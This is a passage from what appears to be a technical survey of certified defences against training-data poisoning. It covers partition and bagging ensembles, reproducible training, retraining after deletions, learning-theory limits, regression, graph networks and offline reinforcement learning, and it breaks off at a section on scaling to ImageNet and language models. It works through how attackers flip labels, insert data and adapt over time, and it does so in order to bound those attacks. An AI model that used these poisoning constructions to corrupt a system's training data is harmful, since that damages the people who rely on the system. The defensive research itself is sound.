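Bagging's certificate also assumes that the attacker does not know the subsamples, so the seed must stay secret for as long as the data can change. A default seed is a poor choice for drawing subsamples. The default in one of NVIDIA's training toolkits is 1234, according to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*. Once the data are final, the defender can publish the seed so that others can check the training. Publishing it then does not help anyone poison that version of the system, but it does make it easier to find inputs on which the sampled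 votes are misleading. The next version needs a new seed. DPA's seeds, like its hash, can be public from the start.

### What bit-for-bit training requires

DPA needs repeatable training rather than secrecy. Sorting the examples and fixing the seeds removes variation from the training program, but not from the hardware and its software libraries.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many threads, and some routines add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the order can also vary because the software often measures the speed of several routines for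 the same operation and picks one, and different routines add in different orders.

According to the documentation of PyTorch, a framework for training neural networks, switching off these timing tests makes the software choose the same routine each time. The routine's results may still vary from run to run unless the user also asks for deterministic algorithms. Some operations have no deterministic version, and PyTorch then stops with an error, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Sometimes the user has to give up a fast component. One recipe for language models in vLLM's *Reproducibility* begins with uninstalling FlashAttention-3, a fast routine for the attention step. A deterministic version of that routine's backward pass reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, according to a measurement cited in *Kernel Contracts* (2026).

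These settings make a run repeatable only in the same environment, and PyTorch's guarantee covers one release on one platform. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call this determinism and reserve "reproducibility" for identical results on different hardware. Fixed seeds don't ensure reproducibility, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that adds numbers in the same order on all hardware and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, and anyone can check any training step on a single consumer machine.

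The overhead of reproducible training depends on how much of the configuration has to stay the same between runs. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for one system that repeats a run on an unchanged configuration. The method of Donaghy and colleagues takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. CertiSum computes exact sums, whose order does not matter, and adds 12% to 60% to the time for each step on larger inputs. In tests of 200 steps, it gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. DPA's models are small enough that even the slowest option may be practical. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models would take eight and a half hours instead of 75 minutes if it took 6.8 times as long.

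DPA's certificate requires only that training is deterministic and that the environment in which each part is trained does not depend on the other parts. Suppose a cluster has two kinds of graphics processor and gives each part to whichever is free. An email inserted into part 12 could delay its training, which could move part 13 to the other kind of processor and change the model trained on part 13. Fixing each part's processor in advance prevents this. The defender can retrain a changed part under newer software without retraining the others, because one example still affects only one part.

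### Randomised learners inside a partition

A partition defence works with a randomised learner if the defender fixes all the seeds before seeing the data. Training is then a deterministic function of the data, and the proof holds for every choice of seeds. The seeds may affect which images get a large certificate, but they cannot make a certificate wrong.

Random variation from the hardware is harder to handle because nobody can set it in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that running the whole process twice could therefore give two different predictions without any attack. The argument that an attack changes at most r votes still holds if we assume the same hardware variation with and without the attack, but a real retraining could change a few more votes.

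A defender could allow for votes that change when training is repeated. With 33 votes against 13, the radius is 10, and allowing for three unstable votes reduces it to 7. But the defender would have to estimate the number of unstable votes by repeating the training, which would make the certificate probabilistic. Bagging avoids the problem because its vote shares already include all the randomness of training.

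Even with perfect settings, a proof with "no probability of error" doesn't rule out errors by the computer that runs the training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report in *OpGuard* that software bugs and hardware glitches can silently corrupt long training runs and be discovered only much later.

### Retraining after a change to the data

Voting defences need little retraining when a training example changes, because most of the models are not trained on that example. The table below continues the CIFAR-10 case, with 50,000 images and 500 per model.

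| Defence | Models in total | Retrained after one insertion or removal | Retrained after one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, k = 100 | 100 | 1 | up to 2 |
| Finite Aggregation, k = 100, d = 10 | 1,000 | 10 | up to 20 |
| Bagging, s = 500 | 1,000 | about 10 on average | about 10 on average |
| Noise added to the full training set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For bagging with T models, the average is about Ts/N, because a subsample of size s contains any given example with probability of about s/N. The defender also has to update the subsamples correctly:

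- After a removal, each draw of the removed example needs a new random draw from the remaining examples.
- After an insertion, the defender goes through all the draws in all the subsamples and switches each one to the new example with probability 1/(N + 1).

The subsamples then have exactly the same distribution as a new draw. If the defender skipped the update after an insertion, no model would be trained on the new example, and the certificate would apply to the old training set.

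Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA training in 2019 to make retraining faster in systems that must delete people's data on request. SISA also trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and combines their predictions. It further divides each part into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the model before each new slice. After a deletion, training resumes from the last saved model that had not used the deleted example.

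Slicing reduces retraining only modestly. If a part has R equal slices, and each stage makes the same number of passes over all the slices added so far, removing a random example requires, on average, a fraction (2R + 1)/(3R) of the part's training. That is 70% for ten slices and never less than two-thirds. Most of the reduction comes from dividing the data into separate parts, which DPA also does.

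SISA does not need to assign examples by their content, because a deletion leaves the other examples where they are. If the defender uses a hash to choose both each example's part and its slice, a majority vote among SISA's models also has DPA's certificate.

DPA's certificates, like the removal bounds of Sosnin and colleagues for single networks, also let a company collect several deletion requests and retrain once. Until then, the company keeps models trained on the deleted data, which the law may not allow. Collecting requests saves less work when the requests are spread over more parts. Fifty random removals affect about 39% of the models in each of the first three rows of the table. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their approach with voting.

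### Data streams and attackers who adapt

Dolejš et al. (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, study a malware detector that continuously collects programs from an outside feed. An ensemble either adds each program to the training data or sends it to a human analyst. The attacker uses public data and a substitute model to design programs to pass this check and poison the detector.

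A certificate for such a system has to cover all the poison in the current training set, however slowly it arrived. An attacker who inserts one program a week exceeds a radius of 20 after 21 weeks. If the company discards data after ten weeks, only about ten poisoned programs are present at any time. Discarding by age is better than keeping a fixed number of programs, such as the latest 50,000, because with a fixed number each inserted program also pushes out a clean one and counts as two changes.

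DPA's certificate covers every training set within the radius, so it holds even if the attacker watches the system and chooses each new example accordingly. But the attacker must not be able to influence which clean examples enter the data. This could happen in the malware pipeline if the company retrains the ensemble on data that the ensemble has let in. One poisoned program could change the ensemble's decisions about many clean programs, and the training set could then differ from the clean one by far more than the number of poisoned programs. A filter trained only on trusted data would avoid this.

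Adaptive attackers pose a further problem for bagging. Retraining only the affected models keeps most of the old subsamples, and attackers may gradually learn something about them from the system's answers. The safe course is to draw all the subsamples again after each batch of new data, which means retraining all 1,000 models instead of a few.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* studies data streams with no fixed limit on the number of poisoned examples. At each step, the attacker supplies the next data point with probability ε and knows everything the learner has done so far. In the closest earlier work, by Wang and Feizi, the attacker also spreads poisoned examples over time but has to choose them all at once.

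Let θ be the learner's current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next step, z the attacker's data point and ℓ(θ) the damage at θ. For any function λ the defender chooses, the long-run average damage is at most

max over θ and z of ( E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) ),

where E is the average over the random next data point. The terms with λ cancel over a long run, because θ′ at one step is θ at the next, and only the damage remains.

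A simple example is a learner that tracks an average with the rule θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is the learning rate. All data lie between −1 and 1, the clean data average 0, and the damage is θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression in brackets reduces to εz, so the long-run average damage is at most ε. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data can push the estimate up by no more than 0.01 on average, whatever they observe and however they time the attack. The bound does not limit how far off the estimate may be at the moment someone uses it.

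## What learning theory says about deterministic and randomised learners

So far, the choice between deterministic and randomised defences has depended on practical matters such as estimation error and repeatable training. In principle, whether a learner needs randomness depends on whether the labels are too noisy for any simple rule to fit them all. If some rule does fit them, a deterministic vote over disjoint parts of the data has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If no rule does, an attacker can defeat any deterministic learner on some tasks where a learner that answers partly at random still performs well.

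The theorems are about the average error over test inputs and assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The attacker knows the test input and its true label, and can replace up to a fraction η of the n training examples.

### When some rule fits every label

A hypothesis class is a set of candidate rules, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. Its VC dimension d measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of labels. For lines in a plane, d is 3, because lines can split three points in all eight ways (unless the points lie in a row) but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. In the realisable setting, at least one rule in the class makes no errors on clean data.

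Hanneke and colleagues prove that the lowest error any learner can guarantee in this setting is proportional to ηd. A deterministic learner achieves it by cutting the training set into about 7ηn consecutive blocks, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. (Cutting by position is safe here because the attacker replaces examples in place and cannot shift the others.) With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, the attacker can replace 100 examples, and the defender trains 700 models on about 143 examples each. The proof has three steps:

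1. With 1/(7η) clean examples, a suitable learner for the class has an average error of at most 7ηd.
2. The chance that a sixth or more of the models misclassify a random test input is therefore at most six times as large, or 42ηd.
3. The attack changes at most a sixth of the blocks. For all other test inputs, fewer than a third of the models are wrong after the attack, so the majority is right.

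For lines and η = 0.1%, this guarantees an error of at most 12.6%. The true figure may be much lower, since Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

The proof that no learner can do fundamentally better uses a task with d possible inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. One input is common, and each of the others makes up η/2 of the data. A rare input appears about ηn/2 times in the training set, so at least half the time the attacker is allowed enough changes to relabel every copy. The training data then contain no information about the input's true label, and any learner gets it wrong half the time, even one whose random choices the attacker cannot see. Rare inputs make up about ηd/2 of all test inputs, so the error is at least of order ηd.

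A vote among linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. For a defender who needs a single linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner with error of order ηd³.

### When the labels are noisy

In the agnostic setting, even the best rule in the class may make errors on clean data, and OPT is its error. Hanneke and colleagues show that a block vote keeps the error under attack below a constant multiple of OPT plus a term proportional to ηd. They also prove that the constant cannot be less than two for deterministic learners.

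The proof uses a task with only one input. Suppose a share p of users mark the same newsletter as spam. The learner sees n users' labels, some of them altered, and predicts the next user's label. If it knew p, it would choose the more common label and be wrong with probability OPT = min(p, 1 − p). The attacker beats any deterministic learner as follows:

1. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts spam from clean labels. If it predicts spam after seeing no spam labels at all, it is always wrong when p = 0, and the attacker needs no poison. The same holds in reverse for p = 1. Otherwise α rises continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals one half at some value q.
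2. The attacker picks a task with p = q, where the learner is equally likely to give either answer. By a 1995 theorem of Michel Talagrand, almost every training set is then within about √(n ln 2n) changes of one that leads to the opposite answer.
3. The attacker looks at the next user's label and makes those changes if the learner would have predicted it. The learner is now almost always wrong. OPT is at most one half, so the error is at least about twice OPT.

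For a learner that returns the majority label, q is one half. Among a million labels, the number marked spam is usually within 1,000 of half a million. An attacker who can change 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of them, makes this learner wrong about 98% of the time, while the best rule is wrong 50% of the time.

This limit also applies to the ideal vote in bagging, because that vote is a fixed function of the training set. In the newsletter example, it gives the same answer as the majority of all labels. Its certificates remain valid, but a nearly tied vote gets a radius close to zero. The attack also depends on the labels being almost evenly split. If 99% of users agreed, the attacker would have to change about 49% of the labels to overturn the majority.

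### Answering at random

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomised learners could do better. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that they can, and that the best of them keep the error within about √(dη) of OPT, up to a logarithmic factor.

For the newsletter, a randomised learner can draw about 1/η labels at random and return their majority. With η = 0.1%, it draws about 1,000 labels, of which the attacker has altered one on average. One altered label changes the result only if the vote is almost tied. When users are evenly split, the attack that made the deterministic learner wrong 98% of the time raises the randomised learner's error from 50% to only about 52.5%.

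An attacker can do some damage to any learner. Unless the learner's clean error is already too high, its chance of predicting spam must rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as p rises from 1/2 − √η to 1/2 + √η. Somewhere in that range, the chance must rise by about √η over an interval 2η wide. An attacker who chooses p in the middle of that interval can make the labels look like those from either end. Larger training sets do not remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which an excess error of this order keeps recurring as the data grow.

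For most classes, a small random subsample is not enough, because a few changed examples can completely alter the rule a learner picks. The learner in the 2025 paper instead picks each rule h with probability proportional to exp(−t·L(h)), where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. For a class of m rules, t = √(ln m/η). The attack changes each L(h) by at most η, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With 1,000 rules and η = 0.1%, that factor is 1.18. A rule whose error rate is five percentage points higher than another's is 1/64 as likely to be picked. For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random subsample to reduce the class to a finite list.

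A guarantee for a randomised learner limits how far an attack can shift the probability of each prediction. The learner cannot have a certificate in the usual sense, because its prediction may change even without an attack.

### Secret and public random choices

The same paper proves that this protection can remain even when the attacker sees the learner's random choices and therefore faces a deterministic learner. The defender draws one random number r between 0 and 1, computes the probability that the original learner would predict spam, and predicts spam if r is no larger than this probability.

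For the newsletter, this means comparing the share of spam labels with a random cutoff near 50%. An attacker who can shift the share by 0.1 percentage points changes the answer only if the cutoff lies between the old share and the new one. The chance of that is at most about 2.5%, and seeing the cutoff does not increase it. For any given cutoff, some value of p would let the attacker succeed almost always, but p was set before the defender drew the cutoff. The protection would fail if the attacker could see the cutoff and then choose which input to target.

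Gao and colleagues had compared secret and public randomness in 2021, in the realisable setting. They show that any class that is learnable without an attacker remains learnable if the number of poisoned examples, b, becomes a vanishing share of the training set as it grows. They give two methods, illustrated here with a million examples and b = 100:

- **Secret randomness.** The defender trains one model on √(n/b) = 100 random examples. The chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. The result is an ordinary rule from the class but has no certificate, and an attacker who knew the draw could simply poison it.
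- **Public randomness.** The defender splits the data into √(nb) = 10,000 parts of 100 examples and takes a vote. The attack reaches at most 1% of the models, even if the attacker knows the split, and each prediction has a certificate.

If the attacker can also reorder the data, the second method assigns examples by a random hash, as in DPA. It numbers repeated copies of an example before hashing them, so they spread across different parts.

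Gao and colleagues also prove that poisoning a fixed share of the training set, however small, can push the error close to 100% once the set is large enough. In their example, the inputs lie on two circles in three-dimensional space, and a plane separates the classes. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A different plane fits the altered labels perfectly, and a learner that finds it misclassifies the target.

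This is consistent with the limit of 42ηd because the attack works only on learners whose clean error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Such a learner eventually detects even a very short arc. In the block vote of Hanneke and colleagues, each model gets about 1/(7η) examples however large the training set is, so most models are trained without any flipped labels. The fixed number of examples also means that the clean error stops improving as the training set grows.

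### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Stated precisely, the conjecture of Wang and colleagues concerns a single test input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture states that, for any learner given N examples, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to the level of random guessing by inserting and removing, on average, at most a constant multiple of N/n examples. (It excludes learners that ignore their data.)

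The argument compares two distributions that differ in the correct label for the input. Let δ be the smallest share of examples that one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who changes a share δ makes them indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues work through three cases:

- **Bijection uncovering.** The inputs form k groups, each with its own label, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k examples. The attacker swaps two labels throughout the data, which alters about 2N/k examples.
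- **Instance memorisation.** There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise each label. This takes on the order of m examples. The attacker removes every copy of the target, about N/m examples.
- **Gaussian classes.** Each of k classes forms a round cloud of points with an unknown centre. The attacker moves the second-nearest class towards the target until it is the nearest, which alters on the order of ΔN/k examples. Here Δ measures how much two clouds differ when their centres are as far apart as the gap between the target's distances to the two nearest classes.

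The proof of the third case is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that learning takes at least on the order of k/Δ examples, but the conjecture also requires that this many be enough. Telling two strongly overlapping clouds apart generally takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples, and the attack then uses far more poison than N/n. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the first two cases as proved.

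If 50.5% of users mark the newsletter as spam, a learner needs about 10,000 labels to identify the more common label with 84% probability. With a million labels, N/n is therefore 100. But the majority among all million labels leads by 10,000, so overturning it takes about 5,000 flips, or 50 times N/n. This ratio grows without limit as the shares approach 50%, so the conjecture cannot hold for noisy labels with the same constant for every task.

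This does not count against DPA, because taking the majority of all labels is DPA with one example per part. With n examples per part, DPA's radius is about N/n times half the vote margin. If the conjecture holds for a task, this radius is within a constant factor of the limit, although another defence could still have a radius several times larger.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for the hardest distributions in a class. In the realisable setting, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε clean examples, and the attacker can replace a share of about ε/d before the error exceeds ε. That is again N/n examples, up to a constant.

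The conjecture also assumes a targeted attack. As the 2023 paper on linear learners points out, it may overestimate attacks on overall accuracy.

### What carries over to neural networks

The last two steps of the block-vote proof work for any deterministic learner, including a network with a fixed seed. The error in the first step then has to be measured, and it is often too high for the bound to be useful. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's networks, each trained on 50 images, were wrong 23% of the time. The bound is six times that error, which is more than 100%, even though the vote was right for almost 96% of test images. Counting the votes for each input gives a much stronger guarantee.

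The bounds based on VC dimension are not useful for standard networks, because their VC dimension d is at least of the order of the number of weights. If d is a million, 42ηd is below 100% only if the attacker controls fewer than one example in 42 million. The best randomised learner is also impractical, because it would have to evaluate a vast number of possible networks. The closest practical method is training with differential privacy, which also limits how far each example can shift the probabilities.

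The factor-of-two limit applies to networks with fixed seeds and to DPA ensembles of them, because the proof covers every deterministic learner. The conjecture is useful mainly as a guide, since nobody knows the smallest n for a task like CIFAR-10. The experiments with AutoAugment fit the conjecture's prediction that learners needing less data tolerate more poison.

Gao and colleagues also tested targeted poisoning on real data, using nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Models with high accuracy when trained on clean data, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to reduce overfitting, did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier for an attacker to change the prediction for one chosen input.

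## Regression, graphs and reinforcement learning

The certificates so far assume that a model outputs one label from a fixed list and that its training examples are not linked to each other. A model that predicts house prices outputs a number instead, and a model that learns from a network of papers has linked examples. A program that learns to play a game from recordings makes thousands of decisions in a row, each of which affects the next.

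### Regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price. Almost any change to the training data shifts that number a little, so it would rarely be possible to guarantee that the prediction stays exactly the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead certify that it stays between a lower and an upper limit chosen by the user.

Their basic method splits the data as DPA does, trains an odd number T of models and returns the median of their predictions. An average would be useless here, because a single poisoned model could output a huge number and drag the average anywhere. The median stays at or below the upper limit as long as at least (T + 1)/2 models do. If m models are at or below the limit, and each insertion or removal can push only one of them above it, the radius is

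r = m − (T + 1)/2.

The same formula applies to the lower limit, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two results. An attacker gains nothing by raising some models' predictions and lowering others, since each raised prediction makes it harder to lower the median.

Suppose nine models value a house at 150, 160, 185, 190, 195, 200, 210, 220 and 240 thousand dollars, and the user accepts anything from 170 to 230. The median is 195, and it stays in this range as long as at least five models are at or below 230 and at least five are at or above 170. Eight models meet the first condition, three more than needed, and seven meet the second, two more than needed. The prediction is therefore safe against two insertions or removals, or one replacement.

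This is DPA's vote with two classes, "within the limit" and "beyond it", so other certificates for two-class votes also apply. Run-Off Election would not help, because with only two classes, neither is eliminated.

In the experiments, a prediction counts as correct if it is within a set distance of the true value. The table compares the partitioned median with the median of the nearest neighbours.

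| Data set | Training records | Allowed error | Accuracy of one model | Parts | Insertions or removals | Certified, partitioned | Certified, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 308,000 | 3 °C | 85.9% | 1,501 | 600 | 54.3% | 22.9% |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% | 73.6% | 501 | 150 | 50.7% | 14.8% |
| Austin house prices | 12,000 | 15% | 71.3% | 301 | 20 | 41.4% | 34.6% |
| Ames house prices | 2,600 | 15% | 90.4% | 125 | 20 | 44.9% | 51.2% |
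| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | 92.7% | 101 | 20 | 40.5% | 31.1% |

On the two largest data sets, splitting barely reduces accuracy, because a simple linear model needs only one or two hundred records. On Ames, each of the 125 models sees about 21 houses, and certified accuracy falls to 70.4% after a single change. The neighbour method uses about half of the training set as neighbours, so its predictions vary little between houses, which makes them inaccurate but very hard to shift. At 80 changes on Ames, it certifies 40.1%, while a partition into 251 parts certifies 0.2%.

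Hammoudeh and Lowd also improve the partitioned median in two ways. First, they let each part train several models, as in Finite Aggregation, and use an integer programme to find the fewest parts that reach enough of those models. On Ames with 25 parts, this raised certified accuracy at 12 changes from 11.0% to 28.2%, but required 17 times as many models. Second, they retrain each model without each of its records in turn. If the prediction stays within the limit every time, pushing that model's prediction past the limit takes at least two removals. With 151 parts, the diamond ensemble could certify at most 75 changes without this check, but with it certified 54.5% of predictions against 105 removals. Training time rose from 0.7 to 322 seconds, and on the weather data with 51 parts it rose from 2.4 seconds to more than four hours. Like Antidote's, this stronger certificate covers only removals.

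The median also works for randomised defences, although Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test one. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that, for defences based on random noise, the method closely resembles an existing technique called median smoothing.

Bagging might do better than partitioning here. For the 54.3% of weather records certified at 600 changes, at least 90% of the 1,501 models give predictions on the safe side of each limit. At exactly 90%, partitioning covers 600 insertions or 300 replacements. If 1,501 models trained on random subsamples of the same size voted the same way, bagging's certificate would cover about 800 insertions or 650 replacements, with an error probability of 0.001 shared among 10,000 inputs. The estimation error is small with so many votes, and the defender could easily train ten times as many models, since each linear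 model trains in about a hundredth of a second.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours over several rounds. A new node linked to a thousand papers can therefore change what the network learns from all of them. Dividing the labelled papers among several models does not limit this effect if every model still uses the whole graph.

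Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, divide the edges instead. Their method, PGNNCert, has three steps:

1. Hash the identifiers of each edge's two endpoints to assign the edge to one of S subgraphs. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes but only about 1/S of the edges.
2. Train one classifier on each subgraph, using all the labels.
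3. Split the test graph in the same way, let each classifier vote on its own subgraph, and apply DPA's bound.

An added or deleted edge changes only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. To classify whole graphs, such as molecules, the method splits every training graph into pieces, and each classifier learns from one piece of each graph.

Splitting by edges is weak against new nodes, because a node with 30 links can influence 30 classifiers. A second version treats each link as two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. A new node can therefore send information to others in only one subgraph, however many links it has. Edges pointing to it appear in other subgraphs, but they affect only the new node.

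| Change to the graph | Classifiers affected, split by edge | Classifiers affected, split by node |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete one edge | 1 | 2 (1 when classifying whole graphs) |
| Add or delete a node with d edges | up to d | 1 |
| Change the features of a node with d edges | up to d | 1 |

In Amazon-C, a network of products, the average node has 71.5 edges. With 50 subgraphs, a certificate can tolerate at most 25 affected classifiers, so splitting by edge could not certify predictions against the deletion of even one typical product.

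The certificates do not cover changed labels, because every classifier is trained on all the labels. For the same reason, added and deleted nodes must be unlabelled when the task is to classify nodes. The proof holds only if nodes with changed features are unlabelled too, since every classifier trains on each labelled node's own features. However, the paper states this restriction only for added and deleted nodes. Node identifiers must also be permanent, because if deleting one node renumbered the rest, their edges would move to other subgraphs.

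PGNNCert keeps all the labels and loses little accuracy. With 50 subgraphs, it is 68% accurate on Cora-ML, compared with 73% for a single network. Dividing the labels, as Gosch and colleagues did on the same dataset, lowers accuracy far more.

Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with bagging on two sets of protein graphs, each with fewer than 600 training graphs. The table gives certified accuracy by the number of edges the attacker can change.

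| Data set | Method | 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGNNCert, split by edge | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| | PGNNCert, split by node | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGNNCert, split by edge | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| | PGNNCert, split by node | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

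Bagging samples whole graphs, so five changed edges in five different graphs count as five poisoned examples, almost 1% of the training set. Bagging's certificate would also cover an attacker who completely rewrites those five graphs and changes their labels. PGNNCert does better because it protects against a much narrower attack.

Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with randomised smoothing for node classification, against an attacker who adds nodes with five edges each. The strongest randomised defence was a variant of node-aware bi-smoothing, a 2024 method that deletes nodes and edges at random and takes a vote over 1,000 samples. It certified more than PGNNCert with splitting by edge, which can cover at most five such nodes, but less than PGNNCert with splitting by node.

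### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries to collect as much reward as possible by learning a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. In the offline version, it learns only from recordings of earlier behaviour. Each recording, or trajectory, lists the situation, action, reward and next situation at each step. An attacker who contributes recordings can poison the policy.

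*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts DPA to this problem. It splits the recordings into parts and trains one policy on each. The policies vote on every action, so each decision has its own radius.

Some decisions have narrow margins, and these may be the ones that matter most, such as where to move the paddle in the game Breakout as the ball comes down. A variant therefore adds up the votes over the last W situations. If 50 policies vote 28 to 22 for "forward" over "wait", and ties go to "forward", the radius for that vote alone is 3. If W is 4 and each of the previous three votes was 45 to 5 for "forward", the total is 163 to 37, a margin of 126. One poisoned recording can corrupt one policy and narrow this margin by at most eight, so the radius rises to at least 15.

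The drawback is that the policy now reacts late. The next table shows average rewards without poison for 50 policies, with W = 4.

| Environment | One policy trained on all recordings | Vote on the current situation | Vote over four situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway (driving) | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

In Freeway the right action is nearly always to go forward, so old votes remain useful. In the other two environments the right action changes quickly, and the larger radius protects a much worse policy.

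COPA also certifies a minimum total reward. For a given number of changes, it computes which actions an attacker could make the vote select. With votes of 30, 15 and 5 and eight changes, the second action could win but the third could not. COPA then follows each possible action to the situation it leads to, and repeats this until the episode ends. The guarantee is the lowest total reward on any branch. It is cautious because the search lets the attacker corrupt different policies at each step, whereas a real attacker has to poison the data once.

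The number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. The method also needs a deterministic environment, in which the same action always has the same result.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by using differential privacy, which limits how far poison can shift the probability of any outcome of training. They train 50 policies on the recordings with random noise in each update. If the total reward lies between 0 and b and J is its expected value without poison, the expected reward after the attack is at least

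e^(−ε) · (J − bδ),

where ε and δ are the privacy parameters for an attack of the given size. The expected reward is the sum, over all levels x, of the probability of earning more than x, and the privacy guarantee applies to each of these probabilities. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the policy keeps at least 61% of its expected reward. Playing a game with a trained policy does not use the training data again, so the guarantee holds for games of any length, for random environments and for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints.

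The defender has to estimate J by playing games. Liu and colleagues play 500 games and subtract a safety allowance of 8.7% of the maximum reward from the estimate. They calculate the allowance as if the games were independent, but each of the 50 policies plays ten of them. With only 50 independent results, the same formula would require an allowance of 27.6%.

Liu and colleagues also certify single actions. They compared their method with COPA on the same recordings, at noise levels that gave a similar reward:

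| Game | Method | Average reward | Average radius in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The gap is large in Freeway and small in Breakout. But the privacy radii may be too large, because for attacks with several changes they rely on the guarantee from *Enhancing the Antidote* that the 2026 privacy paper disputes.

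The paper's headline comparison is misleading because it compares percentages of datasets of very different sizes. It reports that the reward guarantee for Freeway stays above half with 7.17% of the recordings poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The new experiments used 976 recordings and COPA's used 121,892, so these percentages correspond to about 70 and 10 poisoned recordings. For Breakout, the counts are about 75 and 16.

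COPA's limit of 25 changes also comes from splitting the data into 50 parts. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, each COPA policy learned Freeway from about 20 recordings. If 20 recordings per part are enough, the original data set could support about 6,000 parts and a limit near 3,000 changes, although training that many game-playing networks would be very expensive.

### Which features of the task matter

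Both approaches can use a median for continuous outputs, so this type of output favours neither. The compute needed to train each model matters more. Models that take little compute to train on large tables of data favour random subsamples, because the defender can train enough of them to make the estimation error small. A median could also extend COPA to continuous actions, for example by certifying a range for a steering angle, but it could not certify a total reward.

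When training examples are connected, deterministic division has an advantage if the defender knows how influence spreads between them. In a graph neural network, influence spreads along edges, so a fixed rule can confine a new node's influence to one classifier. A random defence has to delete much of the graph to have a good chance of leaving that node out.

For sequential decisions, differential privacy is better suited to protecting the total reward of a long or unpredictable episode. For a series of critical actions, such as braking for pedestrians, a partition has the advantage that its certificates have no error probability to accumulate over the steps. With a randomised defence, if 50 randomly trained policies all choose the same one of three actions, the defender can conclude, with an error probability of 0.1%, that such a policy chooses that action at least 85% of the time. Keeping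 the total error probability at 0.1% over 1,000 steps lowers the 85% to 74%, which reduces the certified radius by about 40% under the simplest privacy bound.

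## Large datasets and language models

The image data sets in earlier sections have at most 60,000 training examples, while current systems learn from millions of images or billions of documents. A defender must check whether an ensemble is still practical and accurate at that size, and whether its certificates still cover realistic attacks.

### A test on 1.3 million images

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran DPA on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, split them into 3 to 16 parts, and trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on each part.

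A model that learns from less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi therefore divide the width of every layer by √k, where k is the number of parts of the training set. Computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so k narrow networks should together take about as long to process a query as one wide network.

| Parts (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | True class in the top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
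|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 52.53% | – | 97.03% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
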